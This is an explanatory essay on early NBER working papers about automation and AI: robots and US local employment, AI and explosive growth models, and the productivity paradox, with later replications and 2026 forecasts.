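# The First NBER Working Papers on Artificial Intelligence, 2017

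## March 2017: industrial robots and local employment

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main US network of academic economists, circulates their new studies as working papers for comment before peer review. Four working papers from 2017 shaped how economists treat automation and artificial intelligence. In March, *Robots and Jobs* by Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how industrial robots had affected employment and wages in the United States. In October, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked whether AI could make economic growth explode. In November, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to explain slow productivity growth, and in December, Korinek and Stiglitz worked out who gains and who loses from AI.

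*Robots and Jobs* concerns machines that weld, paint and pack, not AI. It came out before the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, which met in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The October, November and December papers have ties to that conference. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb edited the conference volume, which came out in May 2019.

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other assets. Many use a task-based model to study how automation affects this split. In the model, production consists of many tasks, each done by either workers or machines, and automation means that machines take over some of the workers' tasks.

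Public debate in 2017 relied instead on estimates of how many jobs could be automated. In 2013, Frey and Osborne, at Oxford, rated 702 occupations by how easily machines could take them over, and estimated that 47 percent of US workers were at risk within two decades. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in 2016 that many workers in those occupations specialise in tasks that are hard to automate, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs in OECD countries were at risk. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not treat such figures as forecasts of job losses, because automating a task may be possible but not profitable, and people who lose one job may find another in a growing industry.

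### Robots in a task-based model

The International Federation of Robotics, which supplies the data, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that its owner can reprogram for several uses. A loom or an elevator does not qualify because it does only one thing. According to the NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary for general readers, the definition also excludes AI.

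Each industry in the model needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra painting cannot make up for a missing weld. Robots can do every task up to some threshold and none beyond it, and progress in robotics raises the threshold. If making a car takes 100 equal tasks and the threshold rises from 10 to 20, workers do 80 tasks per car instead of 90. Each car then needs 11 percent less labour, a reduction called the displacement effect.

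The productivity effect, by contrast, raises employment. Firms switch to robots because they are cheaper than workers, so the cost of a car falls. People then buy more cars, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution between industries (how easily one product stands in for another), and the car industry hires more workers for the 80 tasks that remain. Buyers also have more money to spend on other things, which raises hiring in other industries. The size of the effect depends on how much of a task's cost the robot saves. A robot that costs 2 percent less than the workers it replaces displaces as many of them as one that costs 50 percent less, but it produces almost no productivity effect.

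In this model, tools that make workers more productive at their existing tasks have no displacement effect. The model therefore predicts that robots will hurt employment but other investment will not, which can be tested with the data.

### Measuring exposure

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each work as one local labour market, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For each of 19 industries, they multiplied the number of robots the industry had added per thousand workers by its share of the zone's jobs, then added up the results. A zone with 10 percent of its jobs in an industry that gained 8 robots per thousand workers, and the rest in industries that gained none, has an exposure of 0.10 × 8 = 0.8. Actual values ranged from 0.12 to 4.87, with Detroit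 the highest. Manufacturing's share of local jobs explains only about 18 percent of the variation in exposure, which also depends heavily on whether the local factories make cars or textiles.

Comparing zones would still mislead if American firms bought robots because of local conditions. Car makers might automate in response to union wage demands, or a recession in Detroit might change what local plants buy. Robot use and employment would then be correlated even if robots had not caused the change in jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used European robot adoption as an instrument, a variable that predicts US robot use but that local US conditions do not affect. If European car plants were also adding robots, the likely reason is that robots had improved. For each industry, they took the 30th percentile of robot growth across nine European countries, because US adoption had tracked that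 percentile, and weighted it by each zone's job mix in 1970, before the robots were introduced. They concede that the instrument fails if a common shock, such as import competition, pushed firms in the same industries to automate on both continents.

Each additional unit of exposure on the European measure was associated with a fall of 0.75 percentage points in the employment rate (private-sector employees as a share of the population) and 1.48 percent in hourly wages. It was also associated with 2.03 more units of US exposure. Dividing both falls by 2.03 gives 0.37 percentage points and 0.73 percent for each additional US robot per thousand workers. This conversion is weak because US robot data by industry start only in 2004, so three years of American adoption are scaled up to represent the whole period.

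The exposed zones do not appear to have been declining before the robots arrived. Between 1970 and 1990, exposure predicts no fall in employment, and no fall in wages once the regression controls for industry mix. Adding controls for Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and routine jobs moved the employment coefficient only from 0.77 to 0.75. The coefficients were similar for car manufacturing and all other industries, although the non-car estimate lost statistical significance in some specifications that use employers' job counts. Growth in computers and in capital overall had no negative effect, as the model predicts. The losses fell mainly on routine manual workers and people without a college degree, and no occupation or education group gained. Losses were about twice as large for men as for women.

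### From zones to the whole country

The 0.37 figure is a difference between zones, which is compatible with almost any national total. Suppose an exposed zone loses 2 jobs per thousand people while an unexposed zone of the same size gains 2, because its residents pay less for cars and spend the savings locally. The difference is 4 jobs per thousand, but national employment is unchanged. If the zones instead lose 5 and 1, the difference is still 4, but the country loses 3 jobs per thousand people. A regression across zones gives the same result in both cases, because any change common to all zones drops out of the comparison. To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade between zones, and their estimate depends on what that model includes.

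| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers (2017 version) | Employment rate | Jobs per robot | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade between zones | −0.37 points | −6.2 | −0.73% |
| Trade between zones | −0.34 points | −5.6 | −0.5% |
| Trade, counting only job losses in the most exposed industries | −0.18 points | −3 | −0.25% |

(The NBER's summary gives 5.6 as the number of jobs lost when a robot arrives in a local labour market. The local figure is 6.2.)

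The figures with trade come from two formulas, which hold approximately for an economy that starts with few robots:

change in employment = (1 + η)/(1 + ε) × (π − 1) × k × exposure

change in wages = ((1 + η)π − η) × k × exposure

Here π is the share of a task's cost that a robot saves, which they set at 0.3 from industry evidence, and k is the number of workers one robot replaces, which their estimates imply is 6.5. The supply terms are ε (0.43), which is how steeply wages must rise to draw in more workers, and η (1.5), which is how steeply robot prices rise as a zone installs more robots.

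The employment formula gives a negative result whatever the other values are, because π, the share of a task's cost that robots save, stays below 1 unless robots are free. The evidence could therefore determine the size of the national job loss, but the model had fixed the sign in advance. This is because the model assumes that people want to work less as their incomes rise, by enough to cancel any hiring boost from higher productivity. Wages could rise or fall in the model. At η = 1.5, they rise once robots save more than 60 percent of a task's cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention very large savings as the one way to overturn both negative results, but under their formula such savings can overturn only the wage result.

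The lowest row of the table counts only the jobs lost in heavily robotised manufacturing. Construction, shops and business services also lost jobs in exposed zones, though they use few robots. A likely reason is that factory workers who lose their jobs spend less locally. Those losses don't belong in a national total if gains elsewhere in the country offset them. The manufacturing loss alone is 0.2 points locally, which implies that a robot replaces 3.3 workers instead of 6.5. Both formulas are proportional to k, so both national effects fall by half.

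Job losses totaled between 360,000 and 670,000 by 2007, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call limited. They expected more losses to follow. In the Boston Consulting Group's aggressive scenario, the US would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025, which would lower the employment rate by 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points. The early part of that period showed little sign of such a pace. A follow-up study by the Century Foundation reported a rise from 0.75 robots per thousand workers in 2009 to 1.81 in 2017, an increase of about one robot per thousand workers in eight years.

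Between the working paper and the peer-reviewed version, the local estimate hardly changed, but the national one fell by two fifths. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, estimates that the local effect reduces employment by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent. The national figures are 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, or 3.3 jobs lost per robot and about 400,000 in all. The instrument is now the average of five countries ahead of the United States in robotics (Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden), and excludes Germany because it was too far ahead. The model changed more than the instrument. It now includes a local service sector, which accounts for about two thirds of the fall in labour demand in an exposed zone, and it spreads the profits from robots across the country. It also assumes that growing richer reduces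 people's willingness to work much less than before, so the sign of the employment effect is no longer fixed by assumption.

The journal version adds evidence by industry. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an industry's labour share between 1992 and 2007, while its output grew. However, Aghion, Jones and Jones had found in October 2017 that robot use had little correlation with capital shares. Extending the comparison of commuting zones to 2014 reduces the employment effect by about 40 percent and increases the wage effect by about the same percentage. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept adjusting and some of the jobs came back.

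### Critics and replications

The press took the working paper as proof that robots were a bigger threat to blue-collar jobs than trade. In May 2017 the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, published *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, which responded as much to the coverage as to the paper. It pointed out that 670,000 jobs lost over 17 years is about 40,000 a year, and that, according to a footnote in the paper, Chinese imports did about three times as much damage as robots. The institute calculated a ratio of four to one for the 2000s.

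The Economic Policy Institute accepted the comparison between zones as high-quality work but rejected the national totals. These totals come from a model in which the labour market clears in both 1990 and 2007 and unions have no influence on wages. But the paper's own estimates show that robots raised unemployment in exposed zones, which is inconsistent with a labour market that clears. The institute acknowledged that a more realistic model might give larger losses. I think the objection is right, and the 2020 revision supports it. The revision used a different model with nearly the same local evidence, and the estimated national loss fell from 0.34 to 0.2 percentage points.

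Econometricians questioned the local estimates, which the institute had not disputed. Exposure is a "shift-share" measure, because it weights national shifts in each industry by local employment shares. Zones with the same industries receive the same shocks, so the 722 zones provide far fewer than 722 independent observations. *Shift-Share Designs* (2018) reanalyzes a well-known study of Chinese imports that has the same structure. The usual confidence interval for that study's employment effect ran from −0.64 to −0.34. The corrected interval ran from −0.79 to −0.18, which was twice as wide but still excluded zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a related correction to their robot estimates and found no systematic difference.

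The correction Acemoglu and Restrepo used offers limited reassurance because it requires many unrelated industry shocks. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that robot adoption does not provide them. Car makers installed 81 percent of new US robots between 2004 and 2016, and the 19 industries carry about as much information as two independent ones would. Acemoglu and Restrepo had already reported that the car industry supplies between 50 and 90 percent of the weight in their main estimates, so other shocks to car-making areas might distort those estimates. Their best answer is to separate the car industry from the others. Each unit of exposure outside the car industry, taken alone, still lowers the employment rate by 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for cars. If the standard error of 0.12 is reliable, the effect outside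 the car industry is real.

In the newest re-estimate, Altindag and colleagues applied the 2020 design to 2004–2016, with Restrepo's help on the code. They found that employment did not fall in the exposed zones, and that it rose among workers aged 55 to 64. They reproduced the original study's losses early in the period, but the effect later turned positive. Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, had found a loss of about 0.34 points for 2000–2014, which overlaps the new period by ten years. Altindag and colleagues think the effect changes as adoption matures. Another possibility is that estimates that depend this heavily on one industry reflect its slump in 2008–09 and its later recovery.

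The two studies also differ on disability. The 2020 version found that robots increased the use of retirement and disability benefits, while the 2026 study found that each additional robot per thousand workers reduced applications for disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. This may be because robots take over strenuous work, which lets people with health problems stay in their jobs.

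Germany is a harder test because it has far more robots, 7.6 per thousand workers according to Equitable Growth's *The rise of robots in the German labour market*. In *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) found that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Wages and the labour share still fell, while productivity rose. The published study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), reports that existing factory workers kept their jobs, many by moving to new tasks in the same plant. The burden fell on young people entering the labour force, who found fewer factory openings.

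Researchers have not settled why the two countries differ. German law makes dismissal costly, which gives firms a reason to retrain workers. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's count, Germany also exports more than six times as many robots per worker as the United States, so it has more of the jobs that come with building them. Studies of individual firms don't settle the question. According to Altindag and colleagues' summary of the research, French and Spanish firms that bought robots grew at the expense of competitors that did not, so hiring at the firms with robots is weak evidence of the effect on total employment.

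The task-based model has held up better than the national job count. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), a study of developing economies, still treats the model as the foundation for research on AI and jobs, and repeats the 2020 estimates without mentioning the dispute over them. The 2017 finding about which workers are most exposed to robots also looks sound. In *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026), a standardised exposure score falls from +0.85 for jobs that require the least education to −1.22 for those that require the most, and from +0.23 for the lowest-paid jobs to −0.65 for the highest-paid. These findings do not automatically apply to AI. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) warns against the analogy because AI may affect wages and unemployment differently from robots.

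## October 2017: automation, economic growth and singularities

For two centuries, machines have taken over one human task after another. Yet for most of the twentieth century, the US economy grew at a steady rate and capital's share of income barely moved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) explained how both could be true and asked whether AI could end this stability by causing explosive growth.

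The steady record is a puzzle because the simplest model of automation predicts something else. In a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of tasks that machines do. The capital share equals α. Output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. Growth exceeds g because people invest part of any extra output in new machines, which raise output again. If g is 1 percent and automation raises α from one third to two thirds, growth doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, and so does the capital share. Nothing like that happened in the twentieth century.

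Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer in 2016 was that people may invent new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues found another answer, which holds even if machines end up doing almost everything.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Slowly improving sectors, including many services, take a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth, a tendency known as Baumol's cost disease.

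How a fall in a product's relative price affects its share of spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between products. At an elasticity of one half, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of food raises the relative quantity people buy by only about 5 percent, so food's share of spending falls. Whenever the elasticity is below one, each product is essential, and the scarcest limits output.

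Aghion and colleagues put this into a task-based model:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the amount of each task that workers or machines carry out, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). They assume that ρ is negative, so the elasticity is below one. If ρ = −1, A = 1 and every task starts at level 1, output is also 1. If machines can then do an infinite amount of half the tasks, the average of 1/X falls from 1 to one half, and output rises only to 2. A tenfold increase in the same tasks would raise it to 1.82.

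Automation therefore pushes the capital share in two directions. Machines take over more tasks, which raises it. But as capital accumulates, the things machines make become cheap, and spending shifts to what people still do. If machines do a fraction f of tasks, then

capital share / labour share = (f/(1 − f))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

When ρ = −1, raising f from one half to two thirds quadruples the first term. A fourfold rise in capital per worker cancels that increase.

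In the first simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth settles at 2 percent a year. The capital share rises from zero and levels off at about one third, so workers still earn about two thirds of income when machines do nearly everything. A fixed workforce works on fewer and fewer tasks, and those are the expensive ones. At ρ = −1, 2 percent growth requires machines to take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. They would do about 63 percent of all tasks after one century and 95 percent after three.

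This result is fragile. If automation is too fast relative to investment, the capital share goes to 100 percent. The simulation also assumes that automation is the only kind of technical progress, so tractors can replace ploughmen but never improve. When Aghion and colleagues let technology improve by 2 percent a year as well, and timed automation to hold the capital share constant, growth kept accelerating. They came closer to the US record by switching automation on and off every 30 years, which can produce a period of slow growth with a high capital share. In the model, near-total automation is compatible with steady growth, but there is little reason to expect the two together.

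### When machines do research

Long-run growth comes from new ideas, so automated research could matter more than automated factories. In the model, the number of new ideas each year is research effort multiplied by A^φ, where A is now the stock of existing ideas. Each discovery makes the next one easier if φ is positive, but ideas get harder to find if it is negative, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones.

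If machines take over research gradually and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, growth rises but does not explode. Its long-run rate is the growth rate of effective research effort divided by 1 − φ. For example, if φ is −1, the number of researchers stays constant, and automation makes each of them 2 percent more effective every year, knowledge grows by 1 percent a year. Without automation, the same researchers could not sustain any constant rate of growth.

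Aghion and colleagues use "singularity" for two more extreme cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result is best read as a sign of how strongly the assumptions push growth upward.

A Type I explosion follows if machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the capital stock. It grows at g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If people invest a fifth of output, a rise in A from 0.5 to 1 adds 10 percentage points to annual growth, and further rises in A add more.

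If machines do all the research instead, the result can be a Type II explosion. In a simplified version, where capital grows in step with knowledge, the annual increase in knowledge is A^(1+φ). With a positive φ, knowledge becomes infinite at

t* = 1/(φ × A₀^φ)

where A₀ is the starting level. For φ = 1/2 and A₀ = 1, that happens at time 2. Knowledge has grown 4-fold by time 1, 16-fold by time 1.5 and 100-fold by time 1.8.

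### Explosion with partial automation

Machines do not have to take over everything, provided the elasticity of substitution is one instead of below one. Plentiful machine work can then make up for scarce human work to a degree that the Baumol model rules out. Output becomes A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α), and new ideas depend on K^β × A^φ, with a constant number of researchers. The outcome depends on a single number:

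γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

Machines do a fraction α of production tasks and a fraction β of research tasks. When knowledge rises by 1 percent, output rises directly by σ percent. The symbol φ has the same meaning as before and must be below 1.

More knowledge raises output, which funds more capital, and more capital speeds up research. The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when knowledge rises by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Their product, γ, is the ratio of the gain after one round of this feedback to the gain before it. The gains shrink with each round if γ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, in which case the economy reaches a Type II explosion.

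If α, β and φ are all one half, γ is 2σ, so an explosion requires σ above one half. If instead σ = 1, machines do all the research (β = 1) and ideas get much harder to find (φ = −2), the second bracket is one third, and γ exceeds 1 only if α exceeds two thirds. At an α of one third, close to capital's traditional share of income, γ is only 0.5. Automating research would then not cause an explosion unless production also became much more automated.

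Charles Jones later wrote "This last step is wrong" beside the printed proof of the γ condition in an annotated copy of the published chapter by Aghion and colleagues. The step, labelled "collecting terms," is supposed to combine several powers of A into A^(γ−1), but the exponents add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3. With α, β and φ at 0.5 and σ at 0.6, that sum is −0.9, while γ − 1 is 0.2, so the inequality fails for any A above 1.

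Philip Trammell, an economist who works on AI and growth, found the mistake and supplied a correct proof of the original result. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) added a second proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. Jones had long thought the problem an excellent test for AI models. The second proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from both equations. Leaving depreciation aside, k then increases at a rate proportional to a power of a, and a at a rate proportional to a power of k. The two exponents multiply to γ. Eventually, a increases at a rate at least proportional to a^η, where η is above 1 exactly when γ is. If η is above 1, a becomes infinite in finite time. Depreciation cannot prevent this, because the feedback between k and a eventually outweighs it.

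The last of the four examples is the one futurists usually describe, in which an AI improves itself first and the economy follows. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's cognitive ability can become infinite in finite time, by the same mathematics as automated research. But if physical tasks are essential to production, infinite intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output, as in the example with ρ = −1. For output to explode, the AI must also invent ways to raise physical productivity without limit.

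### Bottlenecks

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. One is that it may not be possible to automate some essential tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, that alone prevents the growth explosions that depend on replacing people.

Ideas may also keep getting harder to find. If the cause is that researchers must spend longer learning what others already know, AI could help, since it can take in far more knowledge than a person. If the best ideas have already been found, AI could only search better among those that remain. Evidence on past research suggests that φ is low or negative, which counts heavily against an explosion from automated research alone, but less so if machines also do most production, as the case with φ = −2 shows.

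Physical limits could hold back growth even after full automation. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics cap their efficiency. The history of computing is good evidence that fast progress in one input does not speed up the rest of the economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could also take over the tasks where progress has been slow, which earlier computers could not do.

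The remaining objection is that automation could weaken the incentive to innovate. An inventor profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. In the paper's appendix, each innovation has a step that machines can do, followed by one that needs human researchers. The faster the machines finish their step, the sooner the next invention arrives and the less the human step earns. In the limit, human research earns nothing and innovation stops. The argument is weaker if machines can do both steps, although someone would still need a reason to pay for the machines.

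### Reception and later use

Patrick Francois wrote the comment that follows the paper in the 2019 conference volume. He accepted that general AI might arrive soon, and wrote about its political consequences rather than its effects on growth.

In 2023, two economists, Seth Benzell and Trammell, reviewed the paper more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published by The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Benzell gave the paper 80 out of 100 and objected to its assumption that people always save the same share of income. If young workers do most of the saving, and automation shifts income to retired owners of capital who spend it, investment falls. In some cases, automation then leaves later generations poorer, which the paper's model cannot produce.

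Trammell gave the paper 92 and called it the best economics paper to date on its subject, despite ten mistakes, none of which overturned its central conclusions. He objected that it played down its most radical implication, which is that if machines do all production and all research, the economy reaches a Type II explosion no matter how hard ideas are to find. The paper never quite states this, but its formula implies it because γ rises without limit as α approaches 1. The three authors replied that they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

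Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) give production more weight than research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, their survey of growth models. In these models, automating production alone reliably causes a dramatic acceleration in growth because machines can then build more machines, while automating research alone may not. They put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today at one or less, and their central question is whether AI will push it above one.

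The survey also weakens the objection from physical limits. If land and other natural resources always earn 5 percent of income, growth no longer accelerates forever. But full automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent, and steady growth rises from 1.5 to 20 times the rate of technical progress. Only resources that are much harder to substitute would stop growth altogether, and Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future.

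Charles Jones has since moved toward the 2017 paper's Baumol argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth could well accelerate, but only after AI and robots have removed the vast majority of "weak links," the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do. He notes that people have access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. At ρ = −1, an infinite supply of any single technology that accounts for 2 percent of income makes the economy only about 2 percent richer.

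Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested the idea on US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their preliminary estimates, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes after a machine takes over a task, as the machine keeps improving. They conclude that weak links make any acceleration slow. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Jones's article.

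Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technical progress could accelerate enormously while measured GDP growth hardly changed. This is possible because real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, and the products that improve fastest can lose share.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters who focus on AI research expect much faster change. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast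 as it had historically. They calculated that AI itself had sped up this progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

The forecast depends heavily on this one estimate, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. But several of the group's simpler methods, which extend recent trends without assuming further speedup from automation, also give 2027 or 2028.

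In a debate hosted by Patel on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts can be compatible with Jones's because they concern what AI can do, not how fast GDP will grow. Even if AI did all office work in 2028, the economy would still depend on physical tasks.

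Kokotajlo and Erdil probably disagree mainly about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in AI research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If many automated researchers can make do with few experiments, better software can produce still better software, and progress can accelerate sharply before anyone builds many more chips. If the elasticity is well below one, computing power limits progress, and millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

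Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, which favours Kokotajlo's forecast. In the other, which accounts for the growing scale of experiments on the most advanced models, the two are complements, which favours Erdil's.

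## November 2017: why productivity growth was slow

Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote about explosive growth when actual growth had slowed. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) examined why measured productivity growth had fallen by half in a decade even though AI was matching people at more and more tasks.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, so economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. In the lightly revised version for the conference volume, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) report that US labour productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other developed countries, and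 leaving out the recession years of 2008 and 2009 hardly changes the result. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that US output would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if the earlier pace had continued.

AI was improving quickly over the same years. The best programs mislabelled more than 30 percent of photographs in 2010 and 2.2 percent in 2017, while people mislabel about 5 percent. The economist Robert Solow had described a similar mismatch in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up in 1995, which at least partly resolved Solow's puzzle.

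### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is false hopes, meaning that AI may turn out to be less useful than its promoters expect. Some earlier predictions about technology were too optimistic. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrongly predicted that researchers would substantially solve artificial intelligence within a generation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that slow productivity growth in one decade is a poor guide to the next. In US data since 1948, an extra percentage point of growth in one decade was followed, on average, by less than 0.1 extra points in the next, and growth in the earlier decade explained under 1 percent of the variation in the later one. The test is weaker than its 50 observations suggest, because they are overlapping ten-year averages from a record that holds fewer than seven separate decades.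 A link five times as strong would still fall within the margin of error. The result is a good reason not to assume the slowdown will continue, but it doesn't support predicting a recovery either.

They also estimated how much technology already in sight could raise productivity. The United States had 3.5 million drivers of trucks, taxis and buses in 2016. If driverless vehicles cut that number to 1.5 million, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what had taken 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 points a year over ten years. If AI replaced 60 percent of the 2.2 million people in US call centres, productivity would rise by another 1 percent. Together, the two changes would offset less than a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown in annual growth, so the optimistic case depends on AI spreading far beyond such examples.

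Another possibility is that productivity growth never slowed and the statistics missed the gains. People spend hours on smartphones and social networks that add little to GDP because many of the services are free. But official figures also missed many benefits of earlier inventions, so mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if the missing share has grown. Four studies with different methods and data found that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

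Redistribution would mean that the gains are real but go to a few firms, while other firms waste effort trying to capture them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI by 2017 were automated trading and targeting online advertisements, and in both, one firm's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between the best firms and average ones had also widened. However, uneven gains do not prove that firms waste resources fighting over them, let alone enough to cancel the benefits for the whole economy.

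### Electricity, computers and delay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favoured implementation lags as the explanation for slow productivity growth, because lags would allow the technology to be as promising as optimists believed even while the statistics were as weak as pessimists said. They argued that AI is a general purpose technology like electricity or the computer, meaning that it spreads across the economy, keeps improving and leads to complementary inventions. Such a technology has little effect on national output until firms have bought enough of it and worked out how to use it.

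At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the switch to modern alternating current began. The first factories to electrify did so to save on power. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them place machines wherever the work required and build effective assembly lines.

Computers took a similar path. They did not reach their long-run share of about 5 percent of business equipment until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. In a 2003 study of individual firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the productivity benefits of computer spending peaked after about seven years.

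In both eras, about 25 years of slow productivity growth came before a decade of fast growth (1915–1924 for electricity and engines, 1995–2004 for computers), and then growth slowed again. After the slowdown of 1924–1932, productivity growth recovered to 2.7 percent a year between 1933 and 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a sign, but not a guarantee, that AI could bring a second wave of fast growth. Two cases are weak evidence, and the economy was also recovering from the Great Depression after 1933.

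Lags can explain why AI had not yet raised productivity growth, but not why growth fell in the mid-2000s, when few firms used machine learning. Even in 2012, private AI companies attracted only $589 million of investment worldwide. Something else must have ended the boom, perhaps fading gains from computers.

### Intangible capital and the J-curve

When a firm redesigns its processes or trains its staff, it is investing in what economists call intangible capital, which national accounts largely miss. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output, and it moves 10 of them to building new processes. The accounts show 90 units from the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even if the new processes are worth as much as the lost output.

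When the processes are ready, the 10 workers return to production and output reaches 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but the true rise is only a fifth, from 100 to 120. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs like the letter J, a comparison suggested by the economist Larry Summers.

The accounts also credit the whole gain to technical progress, although part of it is a return on the 10 workers' earlier effort. Brynjolfsson and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting error in total factor productivity growth:

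error = c × growth of hidden capital − i × growth of hidden investment

Suppose hidden investment is 2 percent of output and doubles in a year, while income from hidden capital is 1 percent of output and hidden capital grows by half. Measured growth is then 1.5 points too low. If hidden investment later levels off while income from hidden capital is 5 percent of output and hidden capital still grows by 10 percent, measured growth is 0.5 points too high.

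This is also mismeasurement, but of firms' investments instead of free consumer services. The effect was probably small in 2017. Companies had spent about $80 billion on driverless vehicles since 2014 and had almost nothing to sell, which may have lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, a fifteenth of the slowdown. The effect could become much larger as AI spreads, because firms had built up about ten dollars of intangible assets for every dollar they invested in computer hardware.

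The same three economists developed the idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) and applied it to computer hardware and software. They estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above its official level. Because this gap built up over decades, it does not by itself explain why growth slowed around 2005.

### Gordon's bet and Acemoglu's estimate

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, regards the computer boom of 1995–2004 as a brief interruption of a long decline in productivity growth. Yet even he forecast, in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (Gordon 2010), that productivity in private nonfarm businesses would grow 2.05 percent a year from 2007 to 2027. The official average for nonfarm businesses from 2007 to 2019 was 1.5 percent.

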